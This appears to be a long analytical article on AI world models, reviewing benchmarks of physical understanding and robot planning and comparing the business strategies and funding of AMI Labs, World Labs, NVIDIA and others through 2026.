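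The strongest results came on 9 November, when NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a world action model that predicts future images and movements together. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* on a test of 50 tasks that the robot had never done. The robot succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes. In another test, a robot that learned only from human demonstrations had to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded 65% of the time.

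However, GR00T 2 still depends heavily on teleoperation. NVIDIA trained it on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, almost twelve years of full-time work for one operator, before the robot saw any of the 50 tasks. It also used about 403,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, so LeCun is still right that people learn from far less. But human video is easier to collect than teleoperation, and more of it seems to help. In a controlled comparison, more human video raised GR00T 2's progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. NVIDIA had also found that an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, more than doubled its average task completion when the human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

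His point about changed surroundings is better supported. A robot that fails at 60% of new tasks until someone shows it how to do them is not ready to work unsupervised in an unfamiliar kitchen, and none of these tests lasted for weeks in an ordinary home.

GR00T 2 also partly supports LeCun's diagnosis. NVIDIA made progress with a model that predicts how the world will change, which LeCun said was missing. But the model predicts images, the method he expected to fail, and it produces movements without searching through alternatives. A separate reasoning model does the higher-level planning.

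General-purpose models also challenge LeCun's view. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo test, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another test, RoboLab-120. These models come from the line of work that LeCun considers a dead end for the physical world. For now, their main weakness is speed. Astra needed 18.56 seconds for each decision, long enough for the fast version of GR00T 2 to make about 150 predictions.

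## What tests show about physical understanding

A robot may complete a task because it has a good model of the world, because its policy is well trained, or because the task is easy. Researchers have therefore also tested the physical understanding of world models more directly.

Tests of world models measure three things: surprise at impossible events, correct continuation of a scene, and successful action. For example, someone who understands what is happening when a toy train enters a tunnel would be surprised if it never came out. They could also describe what happens next, including roughly when the engine will appear, and put a hand at the far end in time to catch the train.

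A model can pass one kind of test and fail the others. A surprise test usually compares two endings. If a model's prediction error is 0.50 when the train comes out and 0.51 when it vanishes, the model passes, although it predicted neither ending well. A continuation test is stricter, because the predicted train has to appear at the right place and time, but a high score doesn't show that the model could predict the effect of braking the train. To support action, a model only has to rank the candidate actions correctly, which it can do with poor predictions if the errors are similar for every action. But even a few errors can ruin a plan, because a planner's search tends to find them.

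### Surprise

Psychologists developed surprise tests for infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA receives the first frames of a video and predicts the representations of the next ones. The program then encodes the actual next frames and measures the prediction's error, which serves as the measure of surprise. The videos come in pairs that differ in a single event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA gets a pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video.

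V-JEPA picked out the physically impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing gives 50%. It was good at detecting objects that vanished or changed shape, but not significantly better than untrained networks at collisions. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two LLMs that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues, who included LeCun and Rabbat, concluded that predicting in a learned representation space is enough for a model to learn to understand intuitive physics.

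Four months later, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, many with a moving camera, in which objects stay out of sight for longer. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear. A model that always predicts one movement less accurately than the other, whether or not the path is blocked, therefore gets only half the pairs right.

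| Tested in 2025 | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The IntPhys column weakens the case for JEPA, because Cosmos, which learned to predict in a space designed for generating video, did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2. VideoMAEv2's poor score therefore reflects that model's own weaknesses more than a weakness of generative models in general. On IntPhys 2, every model scored close to chance. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason, because a model that has lost track of a hidden object can't detect that the object failed to reappear.

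Video models still fall short of people in later tests. Some of these tests train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's frozen representations to tell possible from impossible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that probes were right roughly 55% to 68% of the time on IntPhys 2, and that diffusion models did about as well as V-JEPA-type encoders. Scores depend heavily on the choice of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored below the video generator LTX-Video with the simplest probe and far above it with the most flexible one. Neither study provides much evidence about general-purpose models such as Gemini 4, and the Gemini score in the table is for a 2025 model.

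Scores also depend on the test settings. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best result on each physical property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting throughout, and V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP, no better than chance. Further training on recordings of physical measurements raised the score to 57.8%.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) casts doubt on the measure itself. Its simulated videos show a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half the videos the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other half it keeps falling.

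| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so the error depended on the movement rather than on whether it was physically possible. Hristov and colleagues then counted every video above a single error threshold as impossible, which wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. In a separate test with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, a single repeated frame often produced a larger error than the original video, even though an unchanging picture should be easy to predict.

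This doesn't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, because the test's groups of four videos rule out such a preference. But it does make a large prediction error, on its own, an unreliable warning for a robot. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) adds that most tests average the error over a large part of the picture or a long stretch of video, so a model may get a pair right because of a difference unrelated to the impossible event.

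### Continuing the scene

Physics-IQ tests whether a video generator can predict the outcome of a real experiment. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 scenarios for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, each twice from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes has a rubber duck in the middle, which should stop the chain. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds.

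Part of the score depends on whether things move in the right places. If $R$ is the set of pixels where something moves in the real video and $G$ the same for the generated one, their overlap is

$$\frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}$$

Suppose the real dominoes move across 100 pixels and the generated ones across 80, with 60 in common. The overlap is 60 divided by 120, or 0.5. Two real takes never match perfectly either, so the model's overlap is divided by theirs. If theirs is 0.8, the model gets 0.5/0.8, or about 63% of what it could reasonably achieve. Other parts of the score measure when things move, how much they move, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take would be.

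Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score in January 2025, 29.5. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic videos but had the lowest physics score, 10.0. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown a real video and one generated by Sora, it picked out the generated one only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. In one example, Runway's generator was supposed to show a burning match going out in a glass of water. Every frame looked convincing, but the generator added a candle, which the match then lit.

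Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but they tested only eight models and could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots and moving the camera, which are failures to follow instructions more than errors in physics. The safe conclusion is that a realistic video is not good evidence of correct physics.

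*Physics-IQ Verified*, a June 2026 audit of the test by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, judged 69 of the 198 prompts unclear or wrong and found movements unrelated to the experiment in 59 of the real videos. The team corrected both, scored each video separately and tested six newer models.

| Model, tested in 2026 | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
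| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Better wording raised Sora 2's score by more than ten points, mostly because the camera then moved less. It also changed which model ranked first. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little, but all six score far below 100.

These are not the highest scores. Rädsch and colleagues report that the record on the original version stood at 62.6 in June, when their six models scored between 24 and 35 on it with the improved prompts. Yuan and colleagues set that record by using a latent world model, one that predicts representations, to guide a video generator. The best result on a test of generators thus came from combining representation prediction with generation, which makes it harder to present JEPA and generative video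 as alternatives. The result is a little surprising after Hristov and colleagues' findings. Perhaps an unreliable signal can still help when it is used only to choose among several versions of the same scene. More recent scores may be higher, since *K2V* (2026) cites a public leaderboard for the corrected test that was online in October.

### Acting on the predictions

In a closed-loop test, an agent acts on a model's predictions, sees the result and predicts again, and is scored on whether it completes the task. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for image and video generators. The agent plans in much the same loop as V-JEPA 2-AC, but one separate program proposes the plans and another scores the generated views. The test translates each plan into the kind of input the model accepts, so a left turn can become a sentence, a new camera angle or a low-level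 command.

The four simulated tasks were identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and handling objects with a robot arm. Generated views helped on all four. In the identification task, a vision-language model alone succeeded 50.3% of the time, in an average of 6.2 steps. With Runway's Gen-4, it succeeded 64.8% of the time, in an average of 4.1 steps.

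A bigger generator, or one with better-looking output, did not necessarily help more. Hunyuan, with 13 billion parameters, and Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion, both scored 57.7% in the object task. In the photograph task, the smaller model scored 40.3% and the larger one 36.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered more whether the generated view followed the proposed movement, and that further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better generator.

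These findings are useful, but they concern decision-making more than physics. In three of the four tasks, the agent moves a camera around a building where nothing else needs to move, so a model could do well at those tasks without being able to predict the effect of a push.

Several tests followed in 2026. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), WorldArena scores models on how well they produce training data, evaluate policies and plan actions, as well as on how their videos look. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes iWorld-Bench, which compares the interactive abilities of 14 models. It also describes a benchmark that tests game-playing agents on 170 tasks in 34 games.

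The result most relevant to AMI's approach came in October. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one JEPA-style model on recordings from several simulators and real robots, with every action described in a phrase such as "move 2 left and 4 up". They compared it with a diffusion-based generative model with the same image encoder, training data and action descriptions. LaLa-World planned at least about as well, cost a sixth as much to train and planned 13.9 times faster. This is better evidence for LeCun's claim about efficiency than the robot comparison with Cosmos, in which the two models had learned from different data. But LaLa-World predicts the future with an adapted language model, Qwen3.5, so the result is weak evidence against LLMs.

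### When the background changes colour

In May 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, published *stable-worldmodel*, which tested how well such planning works when the scene changes. The test used Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. It covered LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM, all trained on recordings of expert play.

Normally, the starting position and the goal also come from an expert's recording. For the harder tests, the researchers took both from recordings of random movements. They then changed one thing about the scene at a time.

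| Test | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings, nothing changed | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random recordings, nothing changed | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the disc | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the disc | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the disc | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
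| Position of the target | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Speed of the disc | 16% | 16% | 14% |

The second row is the fair baseline for the changes below it. Changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, although the colour does not affect how the block moves. LeWorldModel did better with green backgrounds, which matched the target's colour in training, and failed with strong reds, blues and purples. The researchers think it had learned to rely on particular contrasts between foreground and background. DINO-WM's success rate often fell only slightly, but it was already low. The percentages appear to come from about 50 attempts per change, so small differences between them are unreliable.

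LeWorldModel had passed a surprise test on the same task two months earlier. Maes and colleagues moved objects to random places in the middle of a recording, and the model's prediction error rose, as it should. So a model can detect that a block has jumped across the table and still fail to push it to a target when the table is red.

Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in the most unfamiliar scenes. Maes and colleagues concluded that current world models "remain far from achieving robust zero-shot generalization", meaning that the models cope badly with conditions absent from their training. They suggested that fixing this may require both new designs and larger scale.

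Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described this study, along with a proof about LeJEPA published at about the same time, as the "sharpest technical test yet" of AMI's bet. That seems too strong. LeWorldModel is tiny by current standards, and nothing in its training would have led it to treat colour as irrelevant. The study also didn't test any video generators, so it can't show that they would have done better.

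Later studies suggest that the problem is at least partly fixable. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) confirmed that irrelevant visual changes can ruin LeWorldModel's plans, and reduced the damage in four simulated environments by predicting a whole trajectory at once instead of step by step. *AdaJEPA* (2026) lets the model keep learning while it acts, which restored much of the performance lost when the lighting changed or when objects became lighter and so moved faster under the same force.

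### What the tests leave open

Few of these tests include more than one kind of world model. Physics-IQ needs video, which a JEPA doesn't produce. World-in-World compares generators with one another. Surprise tests have covered both V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, but they require a model's prediction errors, which Genie 4 users don't see. World Labs' published benchmarks for Atlas measure camera control and the reconstruction of places. AMI Labs has not released a model to test.

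Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. LeWorldModel succeeded at Push-T 94% of the time in the May study but 59.4% in LaLa-World's comparison, where it was trained and tested under different conditions.

Closed systems create further problems for testing. Motamed and colleagues left out a popular generator from Luma because its terms of use prohibited benchmarking. A company can also change a model without changing its name, so a ranking applies only to the version running at the time of the test. With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on Physics-IQ in a single run in October 2025 and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues checked their procedure and confirmed the drop.

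### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would have to give every system the same task and let each produce its usual kind of output. An independent laboratory could use a robot arm that pushes household objects across a table. The laboratory would record the commands and camera images from a few hundred hours of pushes, then give every team the same recordings to adapt its model. The test objects would be new, and some would look identical but have different weights inside or different material underneath.

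Before each test, the robot would nudge the object gently on camera so that a model could estimate its weight and friction from the video. Each system would receive the same video and the same list of 64 possible pushes, and would predict the results using its own method. For scenes from Marble or Atlas, a physics engine would calculate the effects of the pushes. To make the predictions comparable, the laboratory would train a small network for each system, using the same labelled examples, to extract the object's predicted position from the system's output.

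This set-up would allow all three kinds of test on the same objects. The surprise test would show each system the real ending and an altered one, and check which was closer to its prediction. The continuation test would measure how far the predicted position was from the real one. In the action test, the robot would carry out the push that each system predicted would leave the object nearest a target. The laboratory would repeat all three tests with a different tablecloth, which should not affect the results, and with a more slippery table, which should change the choice of push.

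The test would also need to compare the world models with a policy that has no world model and with a physics engine given the true weight and friction. If the policy did as well as the world models, the task would be too easy to show anything about them.

The number of attempts matters as well. To have an 80% chance of telling a system that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

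$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

attempts. Five systems would need almost 1,800, slightly more than Google DeepMind ran on real robots to check its Veo simulator. Companies could keep their models private and answer through an online connection, provided they agreed not to change the model until the test was over.

Even then, the experiment would compare finished systems, and one might do better only because its company had more training data. To compare the methods, the laboratory would also have to train a JEPA and a video generator of equal size from scratch on the same footage. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a very small scale, with a single moving point and two models that differ only in whether they predict the representation or the input.

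Varying the time allowed for each decision would reveal the most. If LeCun is right about efficiency, a JEPA will win when each system has one second to choose. If its lead disappeared when each had ten minutes, the generator would have learned the physics just as well but be slower to use it. If the JEPA still led after ten minutes, that would be much better evidence that learning to generate pictures of the world is a poor way to learn how it behaves.

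## What each company planned to sell

AMI Labs had nothing to sell in January 2026 and planned years of research before it had a product. World Labs was already charging for Marble, and Google offered Genie through a paid subscription. NVIDIA gave Cosmos away for free, mostly to people who would need NVIDIA chips to run it.

| Company | Who would pay | For what | When | How open was the model? | Source of money |
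|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Industrial companies, Nabla | Licences | Not for some years | Open papers and code promised | Investors, still in talks |
| World Labs | Designers, studios, developers | Marble and access to it for other software | Already | Closed, but users could export scenes | Investors and sales |
| Google | Subscribers | An AI plan that included Project Genie | Already | Closed | Google's other businesses |
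| NVIDIA | Developers of robots and cars | Chips | Already | Free to download | Chip sales |
| 1X | Households | The NEO robot | As it delivered robots | Closed | Investors and robot sales |

### Who would pay

World Labs' product, Marble, generates 3D places, such as a castle, that a studio would otherwise pay artists to model. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, a blockbuster title can cost a studio more than $300 million, and studios spend 30% to 40% of their budgets on 3D modelling and design. For a $300 million title, that would be $90 million to $120 million. Marble could replace only part of this work because it makes places, not characters, but even a tenth would be worth about $10 million. Contrary Research also mentions robotics companies, which can pay over $100,000 for one set of synthetic 3D training data.

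Google did not need Genie to cover its costs. Each user occupies part of a cluster of Google's chips for as long as the session lasts, which may be one reason the company began with its highest-paying subscribers. On the day Google opened up access, shares in game companies fell by about 21% at Unity, 15% at Roblox and 9% at Take-Two, according to the newsletter *Checking in on World Models*. The prototype's worlds lasted only 60 seconds, so investors were presumably pricing in what later versions might do.

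According to the newsletter, games come before robots because a mistake in a game is at worst funny, while the same mistake by a robot holding a kitchen knife could injure someone. Customers of World Labs and Google only had to look at the results, so the two companies could sell models that were still often wrong.

NVIDIA makes money from its free models indirectly, because a developer who downloads Cosmos needs chips to adapt it and more to run it. NVIDIA's driving simulator with seven cameras and lidar, for example, uses 16 chips. Selling chips also makes NVIDIA less dependent than the other companies on choosing the right kind of world model, since training a JEPA requires chips too.

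1X's customers would be buying a robot, NEO, and would not use a world model directly. They would buy NEO if it could do chores such as clearing a table, whether its software predicted video, predicted representations or made no predictions. 1X could therefore change the software's method without changing its product, but a good world model would not make NEO sell if its hands kept breaking.

AMI's intended customers were harder to serve. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that no existing technique could build a complete model of a steelworks or a chemical plant. He also suggested smart glasses that help the wearer by recognising what they are doing and predicting the next step. He said that Meta, which sells smart glasses, could be AMI's first customer because the two companies were not competing directly.

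Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes in *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* how an industrial product would work. The model would take in a customer's sensor readings, adapt to that site, simulate several possible actions and choose a safe one. In a steelworks, an operator might ask what would happen if the furnace ran ten degrees hotter, and get a prediction without risking a batch of steel. Sacra also mentions an option for companies in regulated industries that must keep the software and data on their own premises.

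Adapting the model to each site could be expensive. Two steelworks may have different furnaces and sensors, and a model can't learn from video what each of a plant's hundreds of sensors measures. If AMI's engineers have to spend months at every plant, the business will be closer to consulting than to selling software. AMI is betting that a general model would make the work at each new site much quicker, which it can show only by trying several.

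### The Nabla agreement

Nabla, LeBrun's medical software company, was the first partner that AMI could name. Smith reported in December 2025 that Nabla would get first access to AMI's world models. Nabla wanted to use them to develop systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. LeBrun stepped down as Nabla's chief executive to run AMI, but stayed on as Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist.

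In spring 2026 Nabla announced an exclusive partnership to build healthcare agents on AMI's models, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. An agent here is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

A world model could suit medicine in principle, with the patient's condition as the state and a dose of a drug as the action. For a patient with high blood pressure, a program could predict the effects of several doses and reject any that would lower the pressure below a safe limit. A regulator can read such a limit more easily than the habits an LLM has picked up in training. But the regulator would also want evidence that the predictions are right, from tests against what happened to real patients.

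The agreement is weak evidence of outside demand, because LeBrun holds senior positions at both AMI and Nabla. It does give AMI a partner that already sells to doctors and knows what they will tolerate. It might also deter other customers, since a rival of Nabla's would hesitate to build a product on models that Nabla gets first.

Nabla's first access to AMI's models is also somewhat at odds with AMI's plans for openness. If AMI released its best models to everyone, Nabla would get only a head start, so AMI would have to withhold something for that access to stay valuable for years.

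### Neither American nor Chinese

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments wanted a credible frontier AI company that was neither Chinese nor American. He said many countries want some control over AI. He expects AI to become a platform, like the software underneath the internet, and most platforms end up open source. He complained that OpenAI had become very closed, that Anthropic always had been, and that American companies were becoming more secretive as competition increased. Chinese companies had released the leading open models, so universities and start-ups outside the United States had largely adopted them.

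He said that if AI assistants come to supply most of what people read, users would have to choose between closed models from American companies and Chinese models adjusted to avoid certain questions about Tiananmen Square. He thought both options were bad for users. He wanted models that anyone could adapt, so that people could have assistants with different languages, values and political leanings, much as they have different newspapers.

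This is a good argument for open language models, which AMI was not planning to build. A model of a chemical plant does not answer questions about political subjects such as Tiananmen Square. A government might still prefer a European supplier for its chemical plants, because a foreign supplier could raise its prices, cut off access or see confidential data. Running the software on the customer's own premises avoids much of that risk, wherever the supplier is based.

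AMI's independence from the United States is also only partial. Two of the five investors that led its first round, Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions, are American, and so is NVIDIA, another backer. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he would remain based in New York. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview with him in a café around the corner from AMI's office there. But AMI's list of investors also includes Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, and Temasek, which belongs to the government of Singapore. This partly supports LeCun's claim about governments, although AMI did not publish how much each investor contributed.

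LeCun has continued to make his case to industry outside the United States and China. On 12 October he spoke in Seoul at a discussion of international cooperation on industrial AI. He said that future robots would need a completely new kind of AI system that predicts the next action as people do and can handle tasks it was not trained for (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Samsung, South Korea's largest electronics company, is one of AMI's investors.

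### What AMI has opened so far

A company can be open by publishing papers, releasing the code that trains a model, or releasing the trained model. A paper lets other researchers check an idea, but only the model is of much immediate use to a small company that cannot afford its own training run. LeCun said venture capitalists liked the open-source plan because their smaller start-ups rely on open models and take a strategic risk if they depend on a closed one.

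In February 2026 Becher reported that AMI planned to publish research and open some of its tools but license its products. In March LeCun described a more selective approach, telling Knees and Holtermann (2026) in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* that AMI would share "selected research advances" with important companies in robotics, wearable devices and manufacturing. Those partnerships would start only in the following months, and he said it was too early to name customers.

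AMI has partly kept its promise to publish. Two papers from October 2026, the text study and *H-JEPA*, carry its name and describe their methods in detail. AMI has not released a model. FutureSearch noted that by August the company's updates page still had only one entry, its funding announcement, and contrasted this with LeCun's old laboratory at Meta, which regularly released trained models along with its papers.

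Eleven months is not long for a new company, and AMI may have no model worth releasing yet. But NVIDIA, a large American company, had let anyone download its Cosmos world models for a year before AMI explained its plans. A developer in Paris or Seoul who wanted an open world model in 2026 could use Cosmos, but AMI had not released one.

### Two rounds of a billion dollars

In December 2025, AMI was reportedly seeking about €500 million at a valuation of around $3.5 billion. On 10 March 2026, it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that the people involved had started calling this first investment a "coconut" round instead of a seed round.

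Bloomberg gave the valuation as $3.5 billion before the new money, which makes about $4.5 billion with it. The new investors therefore received roughly

$$\frac{1.03}{3.5 + 1.03} \approx 23\%$$

of the company. Sacra put the staff at about ten people at launch, with a target of 30 to 50 within six months. The valuation was mostly a judgement about the founders.

World Labs raised $1 billion in February, including $200 million from Autodesk, at a valuation reportedly near $5 billion. Autodesk sells design software to architects, engineers and film studios, who might also use Marble. The other investors included AMD, NVIDIA and Sea, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD.

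NVIDIA and Sea backed both AMI and World Labs. Backing both made sense for NVIDIA because each company would spend much of its money on computing. Sea had once employed Min Lin, one of AMI's founders. An investor in both companies also doesn't need to decide whether LeCun or Li is right, and could do well if each is right about a different market.

The newsletter *Right Once Drift Wrong* pointed out that neither company had a mature product, and advised investors to treat the rounds as bets on a scientific question. It also cited LeBrun's remark to TechCrunch that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to raise funding, and took this as a sign that the term was about to lose its meaning. In December 2025, experts had already told Tech Brew (2025) that "world model" was vague and at risk of becoming overhyped, as "agent" had been.

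LeBrun had an interest in saying this, because AMI had just raised its money and would benefit if investors distrusted the next companies to seek funding. Still, investors did fund very different companies under the same label. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the investment firm Kindred Ventures was backing Overworld, which builds game worlds that respond to the player, and Causal Labs, which builds models to predict the weather. A weather forecast predicts how the world will change, but it doesn't usually take an action as input, so it would not meet LeCun's definition.

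### AMD buys World Labs

On 28 September 2026 the chip maker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, paid entirely in AMD shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, reported that AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approved. AMD announced the completion on 16 November, seven weeks after the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, a cofounder of World Labs, became an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su.

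Su was an early investor in World Labs, and AMD had been working with the company since 2025 to make its models train and run efficiently on AMD's chips. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (March 2026) explained the attraction by arguing that generating pixels was no longer the hard part, and that the systems that mattered would understand space and simulate the results of actions. That description is closer to AMI's aim than to what Marble did at the time.

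The price was about 64% above World Labs' reported February valuation. This was a good result for its investors but weak evidence that many people were buying 3D scenes. AMD's stated reasons concern chips. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) describes a plan for the World Labs team to continue its model research and work with AMD's engineers, so that what the team learns can influence future hardware. For example, a model like RTFM has to search a growing store of earlier frames while the user waits, and engineers who know this early can plan chips with enough memory.

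Without a focused effort on hardware, Li wrote, AI is "hobbled in efficiency" and, for World Labs' purposes, stays confined to the digital world.

World Labs opened Atlas to everyone four days before AMD announced that the purchase was complete, and its website still offers scene-building tools, access for developers and a connection to the 3D program Blender. The site presents Atlas as the current model and shows Marble mainly through projects people have made with it. Job applicants now go to AMD's recruitment page.

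AMD may eventually change what World Labs sells. As an independent company, World Labs had to charge enough for its scenes to cover the cost of making them. AMD can afford to lose money on scenes if they help it sell chips, which is how NVIDIA already treats Cosmos. Su said the purchase would strengthen "the open AI ecosystem", and one way to do that would be to give models away. Free models would also make business harder for any company that hoped to make its money from world models alone, including AMI.

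If NVIDIA still held its World Labs shares when the sale to AMD closed, it will have received AMD shares for them, making it a small shareholder in its main competitor.

### When AMI might have a product

People at AMI have given different timetables. In February LeBrun estimated that the first work usable in a product was about a year away. FutureSearch collected other timetables from LeCun, who told Wired at the launch that AMI would release its first models "quickly", and told the BBC in July that the company would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch also says he has indicated that there may be no product for about five years.

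These estimates are compatible if they refer to different things. AMI could release a small research model soon, test a larger one in a partner's factory in 2027, and still need until 2031 for a product that many factories can buy. That reading is generous, though, and it makes the promises hard to check, because judging whether AMI is late requires knowing which of these it was supposed to have finished.

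FutureSearch forecasts May 2028 for AMI Labs' first public product, model or developer access, with an 80% chance that it comes between March 2027 and January 2031. Private factory trials and anything only Nabla can use would not count. FutureSearch says it believes in LLMs, so it may be too pessimistic about a company founded on the opposite view. Most of LeCun's own estimates still fall within its wide range.

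AMI should not have to hurry for lack of money. If it spends $200 million a year on computing and salaries, its first round would last just over five years, about as long as the slowest of the timetables. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 50% chance that AMI sets no new valuation by the end of 2027, because a team of 30 to 50 people could work for years on the money it has already raised.

In August LeCun became a partner at 224 Ventures, an investment firm, while remaining AMI's executive chairman. FutureSearch considers this only a mild risk because LeBrun was already running the company day to day. LeCun's interview with Forlini, published on 1 October, gave no sign of a change of direction. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the interview and describes AMI as building world models for industry, as LeCun had in January.

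AMI's two leaders differ in how they present world models to customers. LeCun said at a symposium in 2025 that world models would be the dominant kind of AI within three to five years, and that nobody "in their right mind" would then use today's sort of LLM, according to Tech Brew. LeBrun told TechCrunch in July 2026 that world models complement LLMs and do not replace them, according to FutureSearch. LeBrun's version is easier to sell, because a hospital that already uses an LLM to write up consultations can add a model that predicts the effects of treatment without deciding that buying the LLM was a mistake.

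### Selling early or waiting

Sacra makes the best case against AMI's plan to spend time on research before selling. In robotics, every machine in use brings in revenue and new sensor data. Sacra compares AMI with Skild, which already sells software for controlling robots, and warns that time in the laboratory may produce a deeper model but delays the customer data that would improve it.

1X trained its January world model on 70 hours of recordings from its NEO robot. If it had a thousand robots in homes, each working an hour a day and sending back recordings with the owner's permission, it would collect 1,000 hours a day, more than 14 times as much. AMI could not easily buy such recordings, even with a billion dollars.

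Not all customers supply useful data. When a designer makes a castle in Marble, World Labs can learn which castles designers like and which corners they regenerate, but not how hard someone must push a chair before it tips over. Google is in a slightly better position because Genie's users choose actions, but the consequences are simulated. Early sales therefore provide the most useful data when the product operates in the physical world, where mistakes also do the most harm.

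AMI might get data without selling anything. A partner that runs a chemical plant may have years of sensor readings and records of what its operators did, and it could let AMI train on these long before it trusted AMI's model to operate a valve. But the partner will probably want to keep the data confidential, and skilled operators rarely let a reactor overheat, so the records contain few examples of the accidents the model most needs to predict.

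LeCun's argument for waiting is that a company with customers has to keep improving what they already bought. He considers the AI industry short-sighted for putting nearly all its effort into LLMs, and thinks better methods will come from research that doesn't have to pay for itself yet. If he is right that generating pixels is a poor way to learn how things behave, a company whose product depends on generating them will find it hard to switch to another method.

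World Labs' history is some evidence against this. Within a year it presented RTFM, Marble and Atlas, which keep a place consistent in different ways. Its customers do not seem to have held it back, perhaps because they cared about getting a usable scene and not about how the model made it. But all three systems produce the same kind of output, places for people to look at, and that is the kind of lock-in LeCun worries about.

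The test results also give AMI a reason to wait. LeWorldModel, a small research model that AMI never offered for sale, usually failed to push a block into place once the background had changed colour. A factory could not use a system with that weakness, and selling one early would mostly have disappointed customers. Waiting makes less sense once a model is good enough for a supervised trial, because AMI would then learn more from a month in one steelworks than from another simulated maze. LeCun's timetable puts that point in 2027.
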